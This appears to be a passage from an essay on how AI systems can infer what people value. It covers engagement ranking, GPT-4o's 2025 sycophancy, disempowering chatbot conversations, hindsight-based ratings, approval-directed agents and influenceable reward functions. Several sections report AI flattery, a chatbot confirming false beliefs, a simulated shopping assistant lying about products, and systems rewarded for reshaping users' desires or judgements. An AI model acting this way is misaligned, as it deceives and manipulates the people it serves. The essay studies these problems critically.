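
Moreish videos aren't always bad for her, since what grabs her may also be what she enjoys. Suppose v rises with p, from 1.5 to 1.7 when p is 0.5 and to 1.82 when p is 0.8. Her benefit then rises from 5 to 6 before falling to 4.2, while the number of videos she watches keeps rising. Up to a point, a platform that maximises her time also benefits her. Kleinberg and colleagues compare this to a host who can safely keep refilling a bowl of salad.

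The model is theoretical, with no data behind it, and it favors the reflective system in two ways. First, it assumes that nobody opens an app on impulse, which would make Mara's visits much better evidence of what she wants than the time she spends there. In fact, she often finds the phone already in her hand. Second, it counts only the reflective system's gains. The impulsive system's liking for each video determines what Mara does but adds nothing to her benefit. Kleinberg and colleagues acknowledge that one could describe a person as having two inconsistent sets of preferences, but they choose to treat the reflective set as the actual one.

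### What Twitter users said they wanted

*Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2025) compares what Twitter's ranking chose for people with what they said they wanted to see. When the study took place in February 2023, the ranking relied on predictions of what users would do, such as reply to a tweet or linger on it.

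The researchers recruited 806 users in the United States. For each user, a browser extension collected the first ten tweets the ranking would have shown, and the researchers also collected the ten most recent tweets from accounts the user followed. This second set is a useful comparison because it reflects whom the user had decided to follow. Users saw all the tweets in random order and said, for each one, whether they wanted Twitter to show them tweets like it.

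Overall, people very slightly preferred the tweets the ranking had chosen to the recent ones, by 0.06 standard deviations, where a standard deviation measures how much the answers varied for the recent tweets. For political tweets, people preferred the recent ones by 0.18 standard deviations.

The political tweets that the ranking selected were also much angrier, by 0.75 standard deviations. Overall, the tweets it selected expressed more hostility to the reader's political opponents, by 0.24, and left readers feeling worse about those opponents, by 0.17. Yet Twitter's own experiments had found that people spend more time on the site with the ranking than without it. So for politics, at least, time spent and stated preference conflict, as in the model of the two systems.

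Milli and colleagues then built a third timeline for each person from the ten tweets, out of about twenty, that she had most wanted to see. It was less angry and less partisan than the engagement-ranked timeline, though mainly because it contained fewer tweets from the other side and less hostility towards her own side. It contained about as much hostility towards her opponents as the engagement-ranked timeline did. There may have been few civil tweets from opponents to include, since there were only about twenty tweets to choose from and half had been selected for engagement.

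The audit shows that a single direct question can give a different answer from a log of behaviour, and that the size of the difference depends heavily on the topic. It doesn't measure the distance between impulse and considered judgement. A participant who answers a question about each of twenty tweets doesn't reflect for long on any of them. She was also asked what she wanted to see, and may have answered without considering whether it was worth seeing. The participants were also younger than Twitter users generally and more likely to be Democrats.

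Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026) examined the feeds of 715 American X users in *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*. They compared the values that posts express with how much the ranking promotes those posts, and traced the misalignment to tensions in what people engage with.

### Thumbs up

Chatbot developers can ask users directly whether they like a response. OpenAI's experience in April 2025 suggests that a thumbs-up can still reflect impulse, as a click can, although it looks more like a considered judgement. An update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, made the chatbot so flattering that users complained and OpenAI withdrew the update.

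OpenAI admitted in its first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and hadn't fully considered how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. The model had come to favour answers that were "overly supportive but disingenuous". Within days, OpenAI published a longer report describing several changes that had each looked beneficial when tested separately, including an additional reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company says, in lines highlighted by the blogger Willison (2025), that the changes together weakened its primary reward signal.

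OpenAI had also tried the update on a small number of users and looked at their ratings, their choices between pairs of answers and their patterns of use. According to *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, a newsletter article about the episode, some of the company's testers thought the model seemed slightly "off", but OpenAI released it because the results from users were good.

OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment and didn't say how much of the flattery came from the ratings rather than the other changes. The people who complained may not have been the ones who pressed thumbs-up, but one person could do both. For example, someone might enjoy being told by a chatbot that her business plan is brilliant, then wish a month later that the chatbot had mentioned the rent. OpenAI said it would respond by giving much more weight to long-term satisfaction.

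### Conversations that people rate highly

Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, looked for a similar pattern in conversations with Claude, a chatbot made by Anthropic, which employed two of the four researchers. They define a person as disempowered in a situation to the extent that her beliefs about it are false, her value judgements aren't authentically her own, or her actions don't fit her values. Because a transcript rarely shows someone's values, they mostly measured the potential for disempowerment, for example whether a user was handing personal decisions over to the chatbot.

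The main sample was 1.5 million conversations from one week in December 2025. One Claude model filtered out irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones, and a stronger one graded the rest from none to severe. On a test set, more than 95 per cent of its grades were within one level of a human's. Severe potential for distorting a user's picture of reality, as when the chatbot agrees that her neighbours are spying on her, appeared in 0.076 per cent of conversations. Severe cases of the other two kinds were rarer. But moderate or severe potential of some kind appeared in about 8 per cent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, and in under 1 per cent of those about software.

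To find out how users felt about such conversations, the researchers used a different sample of over 500,000 conversations that users had rated between late 2024 and late 2025. Conversations with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment received a thumbs-up more often than average. This was true of all three kinds, whether the chatbot was confirming doubtful beliefs, passing moral judgement on people in the user's life or writing the user's messages.

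The researchers also looked for signs that the harm had happened. Some users sent a partner or relative a message Claude had drafted, then came back to say they regretted it. The study's summaries include phrases such as "it wasn't me" and "I should have listened to my own intuition". Conversations with signs of regrettable actions or borrowed value judgements were rated much lower than average. But most users who had adopted a false belief and acted on it, for example by ending a relationship, went on believing it, and conversations of this kind were rated higher than average.

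Sharma and colleagues didn't contact users afterwards and could find regret only when someone expressed it in the same conversation, so the study doesn't quite show that people approve at the time and are sorry later. A rating also covers the whole conversation, so someone who sent the message, returned in tears and then pressed thumbs-down was rating it with hindsight. Nobody knows how many of the satisfied users changed their minds without telling the chatbot. The researchers also allow that some people may have a lasting wish to defer to someone else.

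They also tested whether a reward model would encourage disempowering answers. They wrote 360 artificial prompts that invited the chatbot to take over, generated 32 answers to each, and used a reward model trained for helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness to pick the best. Picking from more answers did not much change how often the chosen answer was disempowering. This is better than the raw ratings would suggest, but the reward model wasn't correcting the problem either.

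### The rational agent inside

The methods and studies so far all set aside some of what people do as a poor guide to what they want. Behavioural economists had been doing this for years when Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016) objected to it in *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*. Economists had traditionally assumed that people's preferences are stable and don't depend on context, and that satisfying them is good. When experiments showed that choices do depend on context, a common response was to call the deviations mistakes and try to reconstruct what people would have chosen if they had reasoned correctly. Infante and colleagues call this purifying preferences.

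"Preference Purification and the Inner Rational Agent" argues that behavioural welfare economics relies on an implausible picture of a human being as a perfectly rational agent trapped inside a psychological shell. The agent has consistent preferences, but the shell distorts them when the person makes choices. If no such agent exists, economists who claim to recover its preferences aren't discovering what people really want.

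Suppose Joe orders soup when soup is at the top of the menu and salad when salad is at the top. He isn't misinformed about soup and hasn't made an error in reasoning. He may have no preference between the two that is independent of the menu. An economist who insists that one of his orders is a mistake has to say which one, and Joe may not be able to settle that by thinking more clearly.

The same objection applies to the doughnut model, which assigns the walker one fixed value for each restaurant and attributes any choices that don't fit to impatience. It applies even more directly to the reflective system in the model of online platforms, which has consistent preferences and accurately forecasts its own weaknesses, but exists alongside an impulsive system that can't stop eating chips. The objection is to treating one part of the model as the real person, and it doesn't show that these models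 predict badly.

Some economists and philosophers who correct preferences don't go this far. In *'On the Econ within'* (2016), Infante and colleagues reply to the philosopher Daniel Hausman and acknowledge that he doesn't fully endorse the approach they criticise. "Econ" is a nickname for the perfectly rational person in economics textbooks.

*The Econ within or the Econ above* defends purification by distinguishing two ideas of rationality. Procedural rationality is about how well a person reasons, which suggests an inner reasoner who would get everything right. Structural rationality is about whether a person's attitudes fit together. On the second idea, Mara's purified preferences can be what her attitudes would look like without their conflicts, and there doesn't have to be an inner reasoner who already has those preferences.

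This removes the inner agent, but an engineer still can't tell from it which attitude to change. Mara could make her attitudes fit together by going to bed, or just as easily by deciding that sleep is overrated.

### When people disown a choice

Infante and colleagues' objection is strongest when an outsider decides what counts as a mistake. But people often decide this for themselves. The smoker wishes he could quit, Beth goes out of her way to avoid a shop she would enter if she passed it, some of Claude's users said that the message they sent wasn't really theirs, and Mara says every Sunday that her late evenings are a waste. None of this requires a second, rational self inside Mara, since the same person who picks up the phone at midnight thinks badly of it at the weekend.

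This is the best reply to the critique, and it also explains why Joe's lunch is different. He has never looked back on a bowl of soup and felt that it wasn't what he wanted. An engineer who treats only disowned choices as errors can leave his orders alone, and doesn't have to construct a complete and consistent set of preferences for him. The reply justifies much less correction than purification does. It supports helping Mara with the phone after eleven, but gives no reason to correct her taste in music.

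The reply supports the judgement account. In these cases, to disown a choice is to believe that it wasn't worth making or didn't serve what one cares about. Lewis could instead describe disowning a choice as a desire not to have had a desire. But then, as Watson objected to Frankfurt, an engineer would still need a reason to side with the desire Mara has on Sunday. The obvious reason is that on Sunday she is calm, remembers how tired she was, and has thought about the choice more than once. That is a reason to trust her judgement, and it is a reason to trust her desire only because the desire follows from the judgement.

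The doughnut model, like other methods that correct for bias, doesn't represent any such thought. It may estimate well what the walker would say about her lunch, but only her actually saying it would answer Infante and colleagues.

A person can judge that something else would have been better without disowning their choice. The retired engineer with the pinball machines thinks he could have spent his weekends better but doesn't regret them, and a system that treated them as lapses would misrepresent his preferences. Mara disowns only part of her evening, since she thinks the first ten minutes are fine.

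A system that waits for people to disown their choices will also miss many of the worst cases. The users who ended relationships because a chatbot had confirmed their suspicions mostly had no regrets. Calling their choices mistakes means pointing out that their beliefs were false, which is a fact about their neighbours or partners rather than their preferences. A judgement account can do this because a considered judgement requires relevant information and theirs rested on falsehoods, but someone other than the user has to notice that the beliefs are false.

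People can also regret a good choice. Huck Finn was ashamed of lying to protect Jim. A system that learned his values by discarding whatever he regretted would have discarded that lie and kept his belief that he should have turned Jim in.

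## Asking people what they value on reflection

A system that counts a choice as a mistake only when the person disowns it has to wait for the mistake to happen. It could instead ask people beforehand what they think is worth doing, and help them think before they answer. Some of the methods researchers have proposed collect judgements people have made, while others predict what people would judge if they thought for longer.

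### Interviews about values

In *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?*, Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman (2024) describe a method called moral graph elicitation, which draws on Taylor's account of how people rank their desires by worth. They define a value as a set of things a person attends to when she chooses, if attending to them is part of living well for her and not just a means to something else. Someone picking a restaurant for dinner with an old friend may check that it is open and look for somewhere that suits an intimate conversation, but only the second counts as a value.

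The method starts with an interview by a chatbot running on GPT-4. In the trial, each participant picked one of three questions that a user might ask ChatGPT. One came from a Christian girl considering an abortion, one from a parent whose ten-year-old wouldn't do his homework, and one from someone asking what weapons the rioters of 6 January used. The chatbot then asked what ChatGPT should consider when answering. If the participant replied with a rule or slogan, the chatbot asked what good thing it was meant to protect, or asked for a story from the participant's own life or about someone they admired.

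The chatbot used the answers to draft a "values card" with a title, a short summary and a list of things to attend to. The card "Igniting Curiosity", for example, lists moments when the user's eyes light up with interest. The participant could ask for changes until she was satisfied. Software then merged cards that seemed to express the same value.

Next, participants read stories by GPT-4 about people who had moved from one value to another in a particular context, and said whether each person had become wiser. Klingefjord and colleagues count a value as wiser if someone who learns to choose by it no longer needs the old one, because the new value clarifies what mattered in the old one or balances it with something else. In one story, a parent who had tried to instil discipline realises that she wanted a sense of achievement all along, and that curiosity is a better way to get it. Participants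 agreed that she had become wiser. They did not rank curiosity against a healthy family environment, because a parent who moved from one to the other would have changed her aim.

When most participants agreed that one value was wiser than another, the researchers drew an arrow in a graph from the less wise value to the wiser one. They then ranked the values with PageRank, a formula designed for ranking web pages, which gives a value a high score if it was judged wiser than other high-scoring values.

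Suppose people consider what Mara's phone should do late at night. They agree that protecting her rest is wiser than entertaining her, obeying her to the letter or nagging her about the time, and that helping her keep to her own earlier decisions is wiser than protecting her rest. Protecting her rest has won three comparisons and helping her keep to her decisions only one, but PageRank, with its usual settings, gives 0.38 to helping her keep to her decisions, 0.34 to protecting her rest and 0.09 to each of the others. The top value has never been compared with those other three. The ranking assumes it would beat them because it beat a value that did, and Klingefjord and colleagues say this assumption needs more research for longer chains of comparisons.

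To train a chatbot on the graph, developers would work out which context a conversation belongs to, look up the wisest value for it, and have people or another model rate possible answers by how well they follow that value. Klingefjord and colleagues left this stage for later.

### What 500 Americans made of it

The trial involved 500 people who represented the United States by age, sex and political affiliation. They typically took 15 minutes, and their answers produced 85 values and 100 arrows. Of the participants, 97 per cent got as far as a values card, and 89 per cent felt well represented by the process. Participants also saw where their value had ended up, between one that others had voted wiser and one that others had voted less wise, and 89 per cent thought this was fair. The method scored higher on questions about trust and representation than an existing one in which people write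 short principles for a chatbot and vote on each other's.

Klingefjord and colleagues hoped the graph would bring out the judgement of people with relevant experience, without anyone having to name the experts first. They found that women who had considered an abortion expressed one value, "Informed Autonomy", more often than any other. As more people took part, this value rose to the top of the PageRank ranking but slipped slightly in a simple count of votes. This is encouraging, but it is one value in one scenario, and it came up in fewer than a quarter of those women's conversations.

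Participants also disagreed little about which values were wiser. *OpenAI x DFT*, the Meaning Alignment Institute's earlier report on the trial, says that 71 possible arrows had enough votes to be considered, and that the organisers dropped only two because people disagreed about the direction. The organisers take this as a sign that people's values conflict less than their slogans do.

Some of the agreement may come from the method. GPT-4 wrote each story to make the change look like a gain in wisdom, so a voter who says yes may be responding to a well-told story. Klingefjord and colleagues acknowledge that the model's biases could sway people. A study could test this by giving half the voters an equally good story about a parent who gives up on curiosity and turns to discipline.

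The researchers published a transcript that raises a different worry. A participant first said that abortion was murder and that the girl should do what Jesus would want. The chatbot later offered her a card called "Religious Adherence", under which ChatGPT should help users follow their religious beliefs. She objected that encouraging a Muslim or a Buddhist to follow their faith would violate her own. The chatbot assured her that the card concerned only how ChatGPT would deal with her, although the organisers wanted a single model for everyone. She then accepted the card for "fellow Christians". Other participants went on to judge a value about personal growth and individual conscience to be wiser than hers.

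The chatbot arguably got past a slogan to something she cared about more. She confirmed that the card was accurate for Christians, and people who disagree about abortion may well agree on how a chatbot should talk to a frightened girl. But her belief that abortion is wrong could itself be a considered judgement, and it doesn't appear on the card. The method records what people attend to when they choose, so it can leave out their conclusions.

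Participants were also rating an interview they had just finished. The Meaning Alignment Institute points out that none of them had used a chatbot trained on the graph, and that satisfaction will probably fall once the graph has consequences some of them dislike.

The Meaning Alignment Institute later released *WiseLLama-8B* (2024), a small model that represents values in the same way. It marks the parts of its answers that a value inspired, so readers can see which consideration lies behind which sentence. But its training data were synthetic, and a language model identified the values through a series of prompts. *WiseLLama-8B* therefore tests the format of the cards more than the idea of learning from people's judgements. *Full-Stack Alignment* (Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, 2025) extends the approach to institutions as well as AI, under the name "thick models of value". All three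 inventors of the method contributed to that paper. Neither project is an independent test of whether moral graphs capture what people would go on endorsing.

### Rating advice after the outcome

People can also misjudge advice because they don't yet know how it will turn out. *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) argues that this gives chatbots an incentive to mislead. If people rate a conversation as soon as it ends, they are rating what they expect to happen, and the chatbot has just influenced their expectations. The paper proposes asking people for the rating after they have seen the outcome, or a simulation of it.

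They tested this mainly on a chatbot that advises shoppers, where they could measure how well the shopper did. Buying nothing scores 0, and buying something that lacks a required feature scores −1. Buying something suitable scores the lowest price the shopper could have paid for that feature, divided by the price she paid. If the cheapest suitable television costs $600 and she pays $800, the score is 0.75.

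Suppose Mara needs a television with 8K resolution and none of the three on sale has it. An honest chatbot tells her so, she buys nothing, and the outcome scores 0. A dishonest one recommends the first television, claiming it is the cheapest with 8K, and she leaves the conversation 90 per cent sure of this. She therefore expects the purchase to score 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−1) = 0.8, but when she gets the television home, it scores −1. She would rate the dishonest chatbot higher if asked straight after the conversation, but the honest one higher if asked a day later.

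Waiting for real outcomes takes time, and some would hurt people, so during training a language model simulates what the shopper does next and whether the product has what she needed. An evaluator sees the simulation before comparing two conversations. The developers can keep the chatbot's claims out of the simulator's prompt so that the chatbot can't bias the simulation in its favour by exaggerating, though the simulator may still be wrong about televisions.

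In simulated shopping, a chatbot trained on immediate ratings got steadily higher satisfaction scores while the outcomes got worse, until they were worse on average than buying nothing. Liang and colleagues then recruited 200 people to shop with either a chatbot trained on immediate ratings or one trained on simulated hindsight.

| | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on simulated hindsight |
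|---|---|---|
| Rating straight after the conversation (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after buyers learned what they had bought | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Score for the outcome | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Rate of regretted purchases | 64% | 23% |

People liked both chatbots about equally at first, so immediate ratings could hardly have told the developers which one was giving bad advice.

In this simple experiment, the researchers gave participants their requirements, and participants chose from a short menu of questions and read answers prepared in advance. Participants only had to judge whether their requirements had been met, not work out what they wanted. During training, another language model acted as the evaluator, so the chatbot learned from predicted human ratings. The results are good evidence that hindsight corrects false beliefs about a product, and so supplies some of the information a considered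 judgement needs.

Hindsight would less clearly help Mara decide about a choir. A simulator can look up whether a television has 8K resolution, but to simulate her first term of rehearsals it would have to predict how she would feel, which is what the engineers were trying to find out. The problem with real hindsight is that the outcome may change the person who judges it. A month after the first injection of Parfit's drug, the patient would rate the next dose highly. Hindsight also fails when later events don't correct a false belief, as with the people who broke up with their partners on a chatbot's advice.

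### An overseer who thinks it over

Arbital's *Approval directed agents* describes Paul Christiano's proposal for using a person's judgement to choose each action a system takes. An agent, Arthur, estimates the rating his overseer, Hugh, would give each possible action "if he considered it at length", then takes the action with the highest expected rating. Christiano contrasts this with an agent that pursues a goal.

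Suppose Mara is the overseer and her assistant is choosing between booking her a place at an open rehearsal and playing her a recording. It estimates that, after long thought, there is a 70 per cent chance she would rate the booking 9 out of 10 and a 30 per cent chance she would find it presumptuous and rate it 1. The expected rating is 0.7 × 9 + 0.3 × 1 = 6.6. If the assistant predicts with certainty that she would rate the recording 7, it plays the recording. It doesn't need a theory of what is good for Mara, and if she thinks booking things without asking is rude, that directly lowers the booking's expected rating.

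But Mara hasn't considered either action at length, and probably not at all, so the assistant relies on a judgement nobody has made. As with the dispositional accounts, designers have to specify the conditions: whether she thinks for an hour or a year, what she reads, whom she talks to, and whether she is tired at midnight or rested on Sunday. Carlsmith's worry about the order in which people learn things also applies. So does the conditional fallacy, since spending hours at midnight considering whether her phone should go dark would itself keep Mara awake.

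The approach is easier to test than extrapolating everything a person values. Engineers can pick a small sample of the assistant's decisions, ask Mara to think about each for a week, and compare her verdicts with the predictions. They can't do this with a prediction about a wiser humanity. A rough predictor might also do less harm than a wrong goal. If it learns from many examples and is slightly inaccurate, the assistant may be only slightly worse. This is plausible for everyday decisions that resemble the sample, but less so for unusual ones, because an agent that always picks the action with the highest predicted rating will tend to pick actions whose ratings the predictor has overestimated.

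Endorsement on reflection also appears in *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), which sets out how Anthropic wants its commercial chatbot, Claude, to think and behave, and which Anthropic uses to train it. Carlsmith, one of the two lead authors, is the same Carlsmith who doubted that idealised attitudes could settle what people should value. The constitution uses a more modest version of the idea, in which whether it is acceptable for people to rely on Claude depends a lot on whether they would endorse doing so on reflection. Someone who asks for code may have no wish to learn programming, but another person may be trying to learn, and would be sorry later if Claude had done all the work.

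Azar (2026) reports in *Anthropic Publishes New Claude AI Constitution* that Anthropic uses the constitution directly in training, to produce synthetic data and to rank responses. Ranking responses by this standard means predicting what a user would endorse, which may again be a judgement she has never made. When she asks for code, though, the prediction is modest and easy to check, because Claude can ask her whether she wants to learn.

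*Reflective Verbal Reward Design for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025), by Carter Blair, Kate Larson and Edith Law, uses a longer dialogue to help people reflect. A language model talks with each person about examples of an AI agent's behaviour. By criticising the examples, the person works out what she wants from the agent. A second language model then reads the dialogue and scores new behaviour on her behalf, so each person gets her own reward model. In studies with 30 participants, this method predicted people's judgements more accurately than a similar one without the reflection. However, accurate predictions don't show that people would make the same judgements a month later.

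### Whether reflection steadies a judgement

A judgement that depends on the order in which someone hears the questions is hard to treat as showing what she values. Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2012) found in *Expertise in Moral Reasoning?* that order influenced professional philosophers' verdicts on moral puzzles about as much as other people's. It also influenced which general principles the philosophers accepted afterwards.

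Schwitzgebel and Cushman, in *Philosophers’ Biased Judgments Persist Despite Training, Expertise and Reflection*, recruited 497 people with graduate degrees in philosophy and 921 other academics to test whether reflection or expertise would make people's judgements depend less on the order of the questions. In one case, a runaway boxcar is about to kill five people, and someone can divert it onto a sidetrack where it will kill one. In another, the only way to save the five is to push a hiker with a heavy backpack into its path. The two acts were rated equally good or bad by 24 per cent of the people who saw the sidetrack case first and 45 per cent of those who saw the hiker case first, so at least a fifth of these answers depended on the order.

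Wording had a larger effect. Participants read about a disease expected to kill 800 people, or a similar nuclear accident, and chose between a safe programme and a risky one. With the disease, the safe programme would save 200 people for certain, and the risky one had a one-in-four chance of saving everybody. Among philosophers, 32 per cent took the risk when the outcomes were described as lives saved, and 79 per cent did when the same outcomes were described as deaths.

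Half of the participants were told to think about arguments on both sides and other ways of describing each case, and had to wait at least 15 seconds before answering. They took about twice as long as the others, but order and wording affected their answers no less. The extra thought did change their answers, as only 39 per cent of this group rated the two boxcar cases the same, compared with 54 per cent of the others. Order and wording also had no less effect on philosophers who claimed expertise on these cases or said they already had stable opinions about them, although these groups were small enough that the study could have missed a modest benefit.

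One possible defence is that people read "200 will be saved" as "at least 200", which would make the two descriptions different. Schwitzgebel and Cushman doubt this, because the wording should then have had the same effect on the second problem each person saw as on the first, but choices on the second problem moved closer to an even split. *Intuitive Expertise in Moral Judgments*, a guest post on the philosophy news site Daily Nous, reports that later studies have confirmed the findings about order.

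The results for principles were weaker. In the second study, order no longer affected whether philosophers accepted the principle that using someone's death as a means is worse than causing it as a side effect. But philosophers did differ on whether it is better or worse to harm someone face to face, depending on whether they had read about pushing a person or dropping him through a trapdoor.

The study shows that a short pause and an instruction to reflect aren't enough to produce a stable judgement, and that a person's report that her opinion is settled is poor evidence that it is. It doesn't show that considered judgements are unstable. The typical participant in the reflective group spent about a minute and a half on the first boxcar case, which is long for a survey but very short for forming a considered judgement in Rawls's sense. Philosophers also chose these puzzles because people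 feel drawn to both answers. Mara, by contrast, has held her view about sleep over many Sundays.

This matters for methods that take about 15 minutes and show each voter three stories. Researchers could vary the order and wording, ask the same people again a few weeks later, and give more weight to judgements that stay the same. This would cost more and leave fewer judgements to use.

### Reasons people make up

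The interviews also rely on people knowing why they make their choices. In a 2005 experiment, Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues showed people pairs of photographs of faces and asked which they found more attractive. Sometimes they used a conjuring trick to hand the person the photograph she had rejected, then asked her to explain her choice. People missed most of the swaps and gave reasons for choosing a face they had turned down, sometimes mentioning features that only that face had. Hall, Johansson and Thomas Strandberg later secretly reversed some of the statements people had rated in a survey of moral opinions. Many participants didn't notice, and argued for the opposite of what they had just said.

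Someone who tells a chatbot what she attends to when advising a friend may likewise be making up a plausible answer on the spot. She may also approve a card that doesn't quite fit her. In the moral graph trial, participants often saw a card from somebody else's interview because the software had judged it equivalent to their own, and 95 per cent felt that such cards represented them well. The researchers could check how much this approval means by offering a few people a card that contradicts what they said. Judging by the participant who refused to encourage other religions, some people would reject it.

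A defender of the judgement account can accept that a person may be wrong about why she picked a photograph. She can still be right about what is worth picking, since a judgement of worth isn't a report on the causes of her behaviour. The reversed surveys are harder to answer, because people defended a judgement they had never made. Perhaps they had no firm view. If so, an interviewer needs a way to tell firm views from weak ones, and can't rely on how fluently people give reasons.

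### When people see that their choices conflict

Kirby Nielsen and John Rehbeck, in *When Choices Are Mistakes* (2022), asked people to judge their own inconsistencies. Participants first said which of several rules they wanted their choices between lotteries to follow, and then made the choices. One rule was that if you prefer A to B and B to C, you should prefer A to C. When participants' choices broke a rule they had accepted, the researchers showed them the conflict and let them change the choices, give up the rule or leave both as they were.

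Many participants accepted the standard rules and, after seeing that their choices conflicted with a rule, changed the choices to fit it. Those who resolved a conflict usually did so this way. Far fewer participants accepted rules that said the opposite, so they weren't simply agreeing to any rule they saw.

This supports considered judgement more strongly than the boxcar study counts against it, because participants saw exactly where two of their own views conflicted and decided for themselves which to keep. As with disowned choices, nobody else had to call the choice a mistake. But the rules are abstract and concern gambles. Someone who readily gives up an intransitive choice between lotteries may not give up one about how to spend her evenings, and participants may keep the rule partly because it sounds more respectable than a hunch. Some participants also left their conflicts unresolved,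 and an engineer shouldn't assume they were careless.

Mara's assistant could use the same procedure. On Sunday she says she wants to be asleep by midnight on work nights, and on Thursday she is still watching videos at half past twelve. On Saturday the assistant could show her both facts and ask what she would like to change. She might ask for a stricter limit, decide that Thursdays are an exception, or accept the contradiction.

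## When the system can change what people want or judge

If the assistant reminds Mara of her late Thursdays every week, the reminders may change how she feels about them. Because the assistant influences Mara as well as keeping notes on her, it can make a wrong description of her come true. Suppose it mistakenly concludes that she likes short videos best and shows her more of them. After a few months she may come to like them best, and her behaviour will seem to confirm the original mistake. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) describes this feedback loop, in which a system's recommendations contaminate the data engineers later train it on. Users become more alike, and the system serves them less well. The engineers' choice of an account of value therefore matters more, because the system will push people towards whatever scores well under that account.

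### Making someone easier to please

If merely possible desires count, a system can do well either by giving Mara what she wants or by getting her to want what it can easily provide. A choir needs a hall, a conductor and thirty other people, but the system can supply endless simple puzzles using almost no resources. Parfit's drug example is the extreme case, in which somebody creates a desire only in order to satisfy it.

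On Lewis's account, the puzzles wouldn't count as valuable for Mara if she fully imagined them and didn't welcome the craving. As with the drug, though, her answer depends on when the system asks. A system that talks to her every day might change her dispositions before it asks, and so change what counts as valuable for her.

In *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, Carroll, Foote and colleagues state the problem mathematically. In their model, a dynamic reward Markov decision process, the reward function depends on the person's state of mind, which the system's actions can change along with the world. Different versions of Mara can give the same day different scores, and the designers have to choose which score to use because the model doesn't specify one.

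Suppose the assistant is planning three days for Mara. If it leaves her tastes alone, her present pursuits are worth 5 a day to her. If it spends the first day changing her tastes, that day is worth nothing to her, but a new pursuit is then worth 10 a day for the other two days. Judged by her original desires, those two days would be worth only 1 each.

| Desires that score the three days | Leave her alone | Change her tastes | Better course |
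|---|---|---|---|
| Her present desires | 5 + 5 + 5 = 15 | 0 + 1 + 1 = 2 | Leave her alone |
| Whatever desires she has each day | 5 + 5 + 5 = 15 | 0 + 10 + 10 = 20 | Change her tastes |
| The desires she ends up with | 5 + 5 + 5 = 15 | 0 + 10 + 10 = 20 | Change her tastes |

The last row assumes that, judging by her new desires, she also scores the first day at 0. The change would still give the highest total as long as she scored that day above −5, and if she looked back gratefully and gave it a 10, the total would be 30. Training would favour the change even if nobody intended it, just as it favours any other way of raising the total.

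The best choice also depends on how far ahead the system plans. Over one day, changing Mara's tastes loses her 5, and over two days the courses tie at 10, so a system that planned only a day ahead would leave her alone. Carroll and colleagues prove a general result for a simple class of cases in which the change is permanent. If the person's average score after the change is higher than any average she could reach without it, scoring by the desires of the moment always favours the change over a long enough period. But planning only a short way ahead can also encourage bad influence. Clickbait gets more clicks today but leaves readers disillusioned later, so it is the best choice only for a system that ignores later effects.

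### Sticking to present desires

Scoring everything by Mara's present desires avoids the problem in the table, but it can also keep people from changing for the better. Carroll and colleagues imagine Charlie, who endorses some unhealthy patterns of thought when a therapy chatbot learns his preferences. The chatbot keeps encouraging those patterns, although he would otherwise have come to question them. If he did start to question them, a system scored by his old preferences would have an incentive to persuade him to endorse them again.

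A system that goes by a person's present desires can even have reason to change that person. In an example adapted from Parfit, Derek wants above all to be a poet. His assistant can motivate him to become one, but once he lives as a poet he will hate it. If his present desires are the standard, the assistant should make him a poet and keep him at it, however miserable he is.

Carroll and colleagues argue that developers already choose between these standards, usually without meaning to. A recommender system that maximises clicks over time uses the desires of the moment. People rate a chatbot's answer after reading it, so their ratings are closer to final desires. These ratings also reward a chatbot for winning the rater over, whether by flattery, as in OpenAI's sycophancy episode, or by hiding information.

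They also doubt that any general formula would choose correctly in every case. In one example, Bob's assistant can turn him into a conspiracy theorist. He scores this at −100 beforehand, but once converted he scores being shown more conspiracy theories at 100. In another, Diana is tired and scrolling on the couch, and her AI trainer can nudge her to work out. She scores the nudge at −100 while tired and at 100 once she has some energy. All the other numbers match too, so a formula that used only the numbers would have to treat the two cases alike. Yet many people would want the assistant to leave Bob alone and the trainer to nudge Diana.

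The model seems to leave out whatever makes the two cases different. Somebody has to decide what to add, because Mara's scores of 0, 10 and 10 could equally describe a choir or a puzzle game.

### Changing what people judge

A system that aims to satisfy Mara's considered judgements can also do better by changing them. The judgement account might seem safer because liking puzzles isn't the same as believing they are worth an evening, but the system could still change what she believes by arguing with her or choosing what she considers. If it shows her only the three nights when she slept well after watching videos before asking her on Sunday, she may sincerely conclude that late nights do no harm.

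On Scanlon's view, this would damage the evidence but not change the truth about sleep. On Dorsey's view, changing her judgement could change what is good for her. His conditions would rule out a judgement based on three selected nights, but perhaps not one that an assistant had steered her towards through years of accurate conversation. Training on the judgements she reports would reward the system equally in all these cases.

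*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI models with human persuaders in four experiments involving 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations. In the first three, people rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text, typically for about 14 minutes, and then rated their agreement again. They didn't know whether their partner was a human or an AI. A control group chatted with an AI about a topic unrelated to politics.

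| Persuader | Shift in agreement, compared with the control group |
|---|---|
| Randomly chosen members of the public | 4.7 points |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 |
| Top performers from a persuasion tournament | 7.2 |
| Elite competitive debaters | 8.3 |
| The same debaters after coaching | 9.7 |
| AI | about 13 |

The debaters had chosen the issues, researched them for about eight hours and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. Their coaching included practice against the AI that had beaten them. The AI lost its advantage only when the researchers limited it to messages about as short and slow as the debaters' own. The limits cut its checkable claims from about 37 per conversation to about 12.

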